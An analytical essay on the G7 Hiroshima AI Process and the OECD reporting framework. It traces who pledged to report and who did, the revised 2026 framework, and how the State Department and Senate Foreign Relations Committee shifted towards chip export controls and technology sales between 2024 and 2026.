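The OECD launched a revised framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency, after a pilot with organizations from seven countries. It separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organizations that put AI systems to use), so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. According to the OECD (2026), it also gives small and medium-sized firms a simpler form and takes account of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Organizations can refer to tools in an existing OECD catalogue instead of describing them from scratch.

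The seven areas stayed the same. Some questions changed, and organizations now answer with a mix of multiple choice and free text, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for companies considering a report.

These changes address several of the criticisms. In the first round, TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems. Sorting questions by role should make such gaps less common, and multiple choice should make at least some answers comparable. But a ticked box shows even less about how well a practice works than a vague paragraph does.

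The OECD still publishes reports without checking them, and its launch announcement mentions neither independent audits nor numerical measures, both of which Bogen and colleagues had recommended. Readers can browse the reports by keyword, country and reporting period, but not by the organization's size or role, two filters the researchers had also suggested. Saeri and colleagues consider version 2.0 an improvement, but note that a company could still complete it without naming the risks it faces or the measures it takes against each one.

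### Who pledged and who reported

The Japanese ministry counted 57 organizations that had pledged to use version 2.0 by the time it opened. The OECD encouraged them to report by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next analysis. It published 31 reports on 2 October. About 21 came from organizations on the pledge list, so the first batch covered a little over a third of those that had pledged. The list of reports gives only publication dates, so some of the 31 may have arrived after the cutoff.

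Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank and Capgemini were among those that had pledged but had no new report online by late November. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so they had not necessarily broken their pledges. Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi reported without being on the pledge list, so absence from it does not indicate a refusal. Meta, which had sat on the task force, appears neither on the pledge list nor among the published reports, and the lists do not show why.

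Sixteen of the 25 first-round organizations had reported again by then, a respectable rate for a voluntary exercise. The OECD had encouraged annual updates, but most of them took about 18 months. Four more reports in November brought the total to 60, from 44 organizations. Ten of the newcomers were French, after none in the first round, and Japanese companies had been the largest group in 2025. A government's interest in the process therefore seems to matter a good deal in getting its companies to report.

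None of the 44 organizations was listed under China or Russia. American officials may learn more from the reports about companies in friendly countries, but the reports contain nothing about the rivals Cardin and Risch asked about.

### The Friends Group

Japan has also gathered support from governments outside the G7. In May 2024 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group for countries that support the process. The group had 66 member countries and regions in March 2026, when it met in Tokyo and announced an action plan for the year, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. A Partners' Community of companies, international organizations and civil society groups, launched in February 2025, helps these governments apply the process and encourages developers to report. It had 38 members by March 2026.

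In June 2025 the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), one of the partners, welcomed the company reports as a step towards accountability but urged the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law.

Friends Group membership does not require a country's companies to report, and under the first version some were not eligible to. The OECD accepted organizations only from its member countries, members of the Global Partnership on AI, and places that had adopted its AI recommendation. Bogen and colleagues found that this excluded organizations from several Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

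## What the State Department and Congress did next, 2024 to 2026

The United States continued to support the Hiroshima AI Process in 2024, President Biden's last full year in office. In March, it and the other G7 members renewed their promise of monitoring tools at Trento. In June, the leaders met in Puglia, Italy, and welcomed support for the process from countries outside the G7, according to the news report *G-7 agrees to launch action plan over AI impact on labour*. More than 50 countries and regions had signed on by then. That year the committee also printed the record of its 2023 hearing, making public the State Department's written defense of the code, which left any enforceable rules to domestic law.

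By June 2025 Congress had passed no broad regulation of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law, nearly half of those as parts of spending or defense bills. By then the State Department had a new secretary, who had different goals for its AI diplomacy.

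### The State Department under Rubio

Marco Rubio, who sat on the committee as a senator in 2023, became Secretary of State in January 2025 and then reorganized the department. When he testified before the committee on 2 June 2026, he described the reorganization's purpose mostly in economic terms. According to the transcript in Rev's *State Department Senate Budget Hearing*, he said that economic bureaus used to work apart from the embassies, and that the regional bureaus and embassies now took the lead. He guessed that more than half of ambassadors' engagements concerned economic matters.

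This structure suits deals with particular countries. No office in it is obviously responsible for a voluntary code agreed by governments on three continents, although a small specialist team could still manage one. Nobody at the hearing mentioned Fick's old bureau, so it is unclear from the testimony who now handles the Hiroshima work.

In 2023 the department had told Senator Cardin that it wanted more staff for AI and a dedicated fund for digital assistance. In 2026, however, it asked Congress for much less money overall. Jeanne Shaheen, the committee's senior Democrat, put the cut at 44%, while Senator Tammy Duckworth put it at about a third. Rubio said he could work with the request but expected Congress to rewrite it.

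Rubio said the United States led the world in AI but could lose that lead. His main example of the department's work was Pax Silica, an American initiative through which governments work together to secure the supplies needed to produce AI, from minerals to chips. He said it had "13 or 14" members, including the United States. In March 2026, Sweden became the first EU country to sign, according to an article that Senator John Barrasso read into the record, so France, Germany and Italy had not joined before then.

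The Code of Conduct covers how a developer tests, secures and describes a model, while Pax Silica covers who can get the materials and machines to build one. Rubio also hoped Pax Silica would bring allies closer to the American position on selling chipmaking equipment to China.

Rubio said that the United States wanted to lead on "the standards that will govern how AI is used", but he named no standard and no forum for writing one. The Hiroshima code would have been a natural example, since the State Department had once presented it as American standards adopted by allies. He then warned that the loss of white-collar jobs could "destabilize societies all over the world", which Ramirez Uribe (2026) quoted in the headline *Rubio says AI advancements could 'destabilize societies all over the world'*.

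### What the United States agreed to in the G7

The second Trump administration joined three G7 texts that supported the process but called for very little action from anyone.

At their summit in Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI for Prosperity. They committed to building trust in AI "by leveraging the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process", and in an annex they promised to "raise awareness" of the OECD's reporting framework. Both passages are about helping small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. The leaders also listed the Friends Group among the initiatives through which they would work with developing countries. They did not repeat their 2023 call on developers to commit to the code of conduct, and they did not mention testing models for dangerous capabilities.

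President Trump's influence may not fully explain this change. The University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, which tracks summit commitments, counted 47 on AI at Kananaskis, 36% of the summit's total, and described Trump as "fully on board". By the group's account, he had been equally on board at Charlevoix in 2018, when 21 of the leaders' 24 AI commitments dealt with risks. Other G7 members were also changing their emphasis by 2025. Britain, for instance, had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February.

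The G7's digital ministers said in Montréal on 9 December 2025 that they "recognize the role" of the reporting framework in building users' trust (G7, 2025). They noted "the interest in its continued uptake" and encouraged the OECD to help readers understand the published reports. They described reporting as voluntary for AI providers and did not ask any of them to report.

The warmest language came from the G7 digital ministers in Paris on 29 May 2026, the day after the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework. They said they "acknowledge" the Hiroshima AI Process and "commend" the revised framework, which they called "a key multi-stakeholder platform" for bringing approaches to risk assessment and reporting closer together. They welcomed efforts to broaden participation and planned talks with the OECD and an international network of AI measurement experts on making risk assessment frameworks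 easier to compare. Bogen and colleagues had found that poor comparability was among the main faults in the company reports, so these talks could be useful if they produce results. Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) counted the United States among the seven countries that reached agreement in Paris after months of negotiation.

The Trump administration, which had dropped much of Biden's AI policy, joined the other G7 governments in praising a reporting framework built on a Biden-era code. The ministers praised only the framework and merely acknowledged the Hiroshima AI Process behind it.

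The leaders met at Evian, France, less than three weeks later. According to Euronews (2026), AI was a major topic, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other technology companies attended. The week before, Trump had told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, citing national security. Anthropic had developed one of these models, Mythos, to find flaws in code, but experts feared it could also make cyberattacks far more powerful. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use American models, partly to strengthen their cyber defenses.

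The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) contains one paragraph on frontier AI. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss its opportunities and risks, and asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information. The statement does not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the code or the reporting framework.

There are fair reasons for that, since it was an economic statement and the code has no rule on which countries may use a model. But the code lists offensive hacking among the risks developers should test for, and under action 4, they should share what they learn about dangerous capabilities with governments. Allies worried about Mythos had good reason to want both the testing and the sharing. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, which will give it a large say in whether the leaders return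 to the process.

### The committee turns to chips and sales

In 2023, Fick gave the committee three ways to respond to rivals who would not follow voluntary rules: out-innovate them, deny them advanced chips, and build a coalition around norms. Committee members' later work on AI focused on the first two.

In November 2025, Senators Tom Cotton and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the committee's East Asia subcommittee, submitted S.Res. 490, *Affirming the critical importance of preserving the United States’ advantage*, which makes the case for American dominance. The resolution would have the Senate applaud efforts to keep advanced chips from China, call for American companies to get such chips ahead of Chinese buyers, and support exporting the American "AI stack" of chips, cloud services and models to allies.

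The sponsors base their argument on computing power. They cite an estimate by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that China would make no more than 200,000 advanced chips that year, and they say American companies produce 43 to 120 times as much computing power as their Chinese equivalents. They do not mention the G7, the code or the OECD in the resolution, and their only request concerning allies is that the United States sell to them. Like the code, a Senate resolution of this kind is non-binding.

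The East Asia subcommittee held a hearing on 2 December 2025, for which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) lists four witnesses. Pete Ricketts, the chairman, called it "essential" to deny Beijing advanced American chips, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. Coons announced a bill, the Safe Chips Act, that would write the administration's existing limits on chip sales to China into law for 30 months. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, saying China could design decent chips but not make them.

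MeriTalk's short news story doesn't mention the G7 or voluntary codes, but that is weak evidence that the four witnesses didn't discuss them. One witness, Tarun Chhabra, led national security policy at Anthropic, which had filed a report under the G7 code that year. Senators could have asked him whether reporting had changed anything inside a leading developer.

In May 2026, Shaheen and Ricketts proposed a bill to create a State Department office that would subsidize allied governments' purchases of American technology and simplify the buying process. A $500 million fund would help pay for it. According to Reuters' *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad*, the bill would also support Pax Silica and cover products including AI models, chips, cloud computing and telecoms equipment. "We can offer a better deal," Shaheen said. Ricketts called American technology "proven,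 reliable, and secure". Reuters mentions no requirement that subsidized sellers follow the code or publish an OECD report, either of which would give foreign buyers some information to support that claim.

Rubio's hearing in June 2026 lasted more than two and a half hours, and Iran took up much of it. The main exchange on AI, with Ricketts, took about four minutes. Ricketts complained that allies had imposed weaker controls on chipmaking equipment than the United States, so their companies could sell China equipment that American companies could not. He promoted his MATCH Act, which Risch, by then the committee's chairman, had co-sponsored. The bill would give the State Department leverage to align allies' controls with American ones and, if talks failed, would stop foreign companies from selling the restricted tools.

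Cardin had asked in 2023 for incentives and penalties to back up the administration's norms. The MATCH Act would penalize allied companies that sell equipment, but it would not affect how anyone tests a model.

Barrasso asked Rubio about his priorities for the coming G7 summit. Rubio listed the Strait of Hormuz, critical minerals and supply chains, the war in Ukraine, and Haiti. He did not list AI, though the hearing took place four days after the Paris declaration and two weeks before the leaders discussed AI at Evian. Nobody at the hearing mentioned Hiroshima or the OECD. Rubio did say that a bad agreement would be "worse than no code of conduct agreement at all", but he was talking about a possible agreement among Southeast Asian countries on conduct in the Indo-Pacific.

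The senators had not asked him about the G7 code either. Shaheen opened by listing committee requests that the department had left unanswered, one for 435 days, and none of the requests concerned AI.

### The Future of AI Innovation Act and the advice to Congress

One bill elsewhere in Congress, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024, came closer to the approach Fick had described. It would have given a permanent legal basis to the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created within the Commerce Department to write guidelines and tests for AI risks. The bill would also have supported coalitions with "like-minded governments" on AI innovation and aligning technical standards.

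The code doesn't specify what counts as an adequate test, and a permanent institute working with its foreign counterparts could have helped to settle that. That version of the bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. The administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The Congressional Research Service, which provides research to members of Congress, covered the Hiroshima AI Process in a short passage of its report of 4 June 2025. The passage says that the Guiding Principles and the code built on the OECD's 2019 principles and were meant to inform national regulation. It does not mention that the code also drew on the White House commitments. It also omits the reporting framework, although the first company reports had been online since April.

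The report presented international cooperation as one of several options. Congress could seek common policy goals with like-minded countries or direct federal agencies to do so. This might help trade and oversight, and some experts warned of a "race to the bottom" if countries competed by cutting corners on safety. The service weighed these points against concerns about competitiveness and did not recommend a course.

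### Controls and sales, or shared codes

The argument for putting export controls first is that they constrain even rivals who follow rules only when it suits them, the problem Risch asked about in 2023. If China cannot buy or make a chip, that limits what its developers can train, whatever its government thinks of American norms. Coons called chips America's "sole competitive critical advantage" in AI at the December hearing. Sales to allies add to the argument, because a government that runs its services on American models and cloud systems has less reason to buy Chinese ones. The code can neither limit what Chinese developers train nor discourage allies from buying Chinese systems.

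But controls also have weaknesses. Chris Miller of Tufts University, who favored tightening them, told the subcommittee that the United States loses control of a chip once it enters China, and that Chinese engineers could build models almost as good as American ones. A president can also loosen controls, a power the Safe Chips Act was meant to limit. In June 2026, Senator Brian Schatz told Rubio that Nvidia, the American chip designer, was going to sell China its H200 chips, which Schatz said were not the best American chips but were better than what China had. He asked what Rubio would say to people who thought China had gained more than the United States from the president's visit, and Rubio pointed to aircraft sales, farm goods and strategic stability. Schatz replied that he did not understand why the United States would sell the chips, then changed the subject without waiting for an answer.

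Shamir and Khullar (2025), two RAND Europe analysts, argued the opposite after the Kananaskis summit in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*. They wrote that the G7 had pioneered voluntary guidelines for leading AI companies and then largely dropped the subject. G7 members control most of the AI supply chain and already cooperate on security, so the analysts thought the G7 was better placed than other international groups to deal with stolen model weights, AI-assisted weapons and systems that escape human control. They proposed joint research on testing, coordinated company disclosures that build on the Hiroshima code of conduct, shared intelligence on AI-enabled attacks, and jointly developed export controls.

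They offered no evidence that the code had made any system safer, which weakens the claim that the G7 gave up something valuable. Their practical proposals are stronger. These include export controls, so a government could adopt the whole list without choosing between restricting chips and supporting codes of conduct. The two approaches compete instead for diplomats' time and senators' attention, and the code has plainly received less of both.

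The dispute over Mythos supports Shamir and Khullar's argument more than the committee's. The model that worried allies was American, so keeping chips from China would not have addressed their concerns. Shamir and Khullar had called for shared intelligence on AI-enabled attacks in June 2025. A year later, after the risk had already appeared, the G7 leaders asked their cyber experts to start sharing more information.
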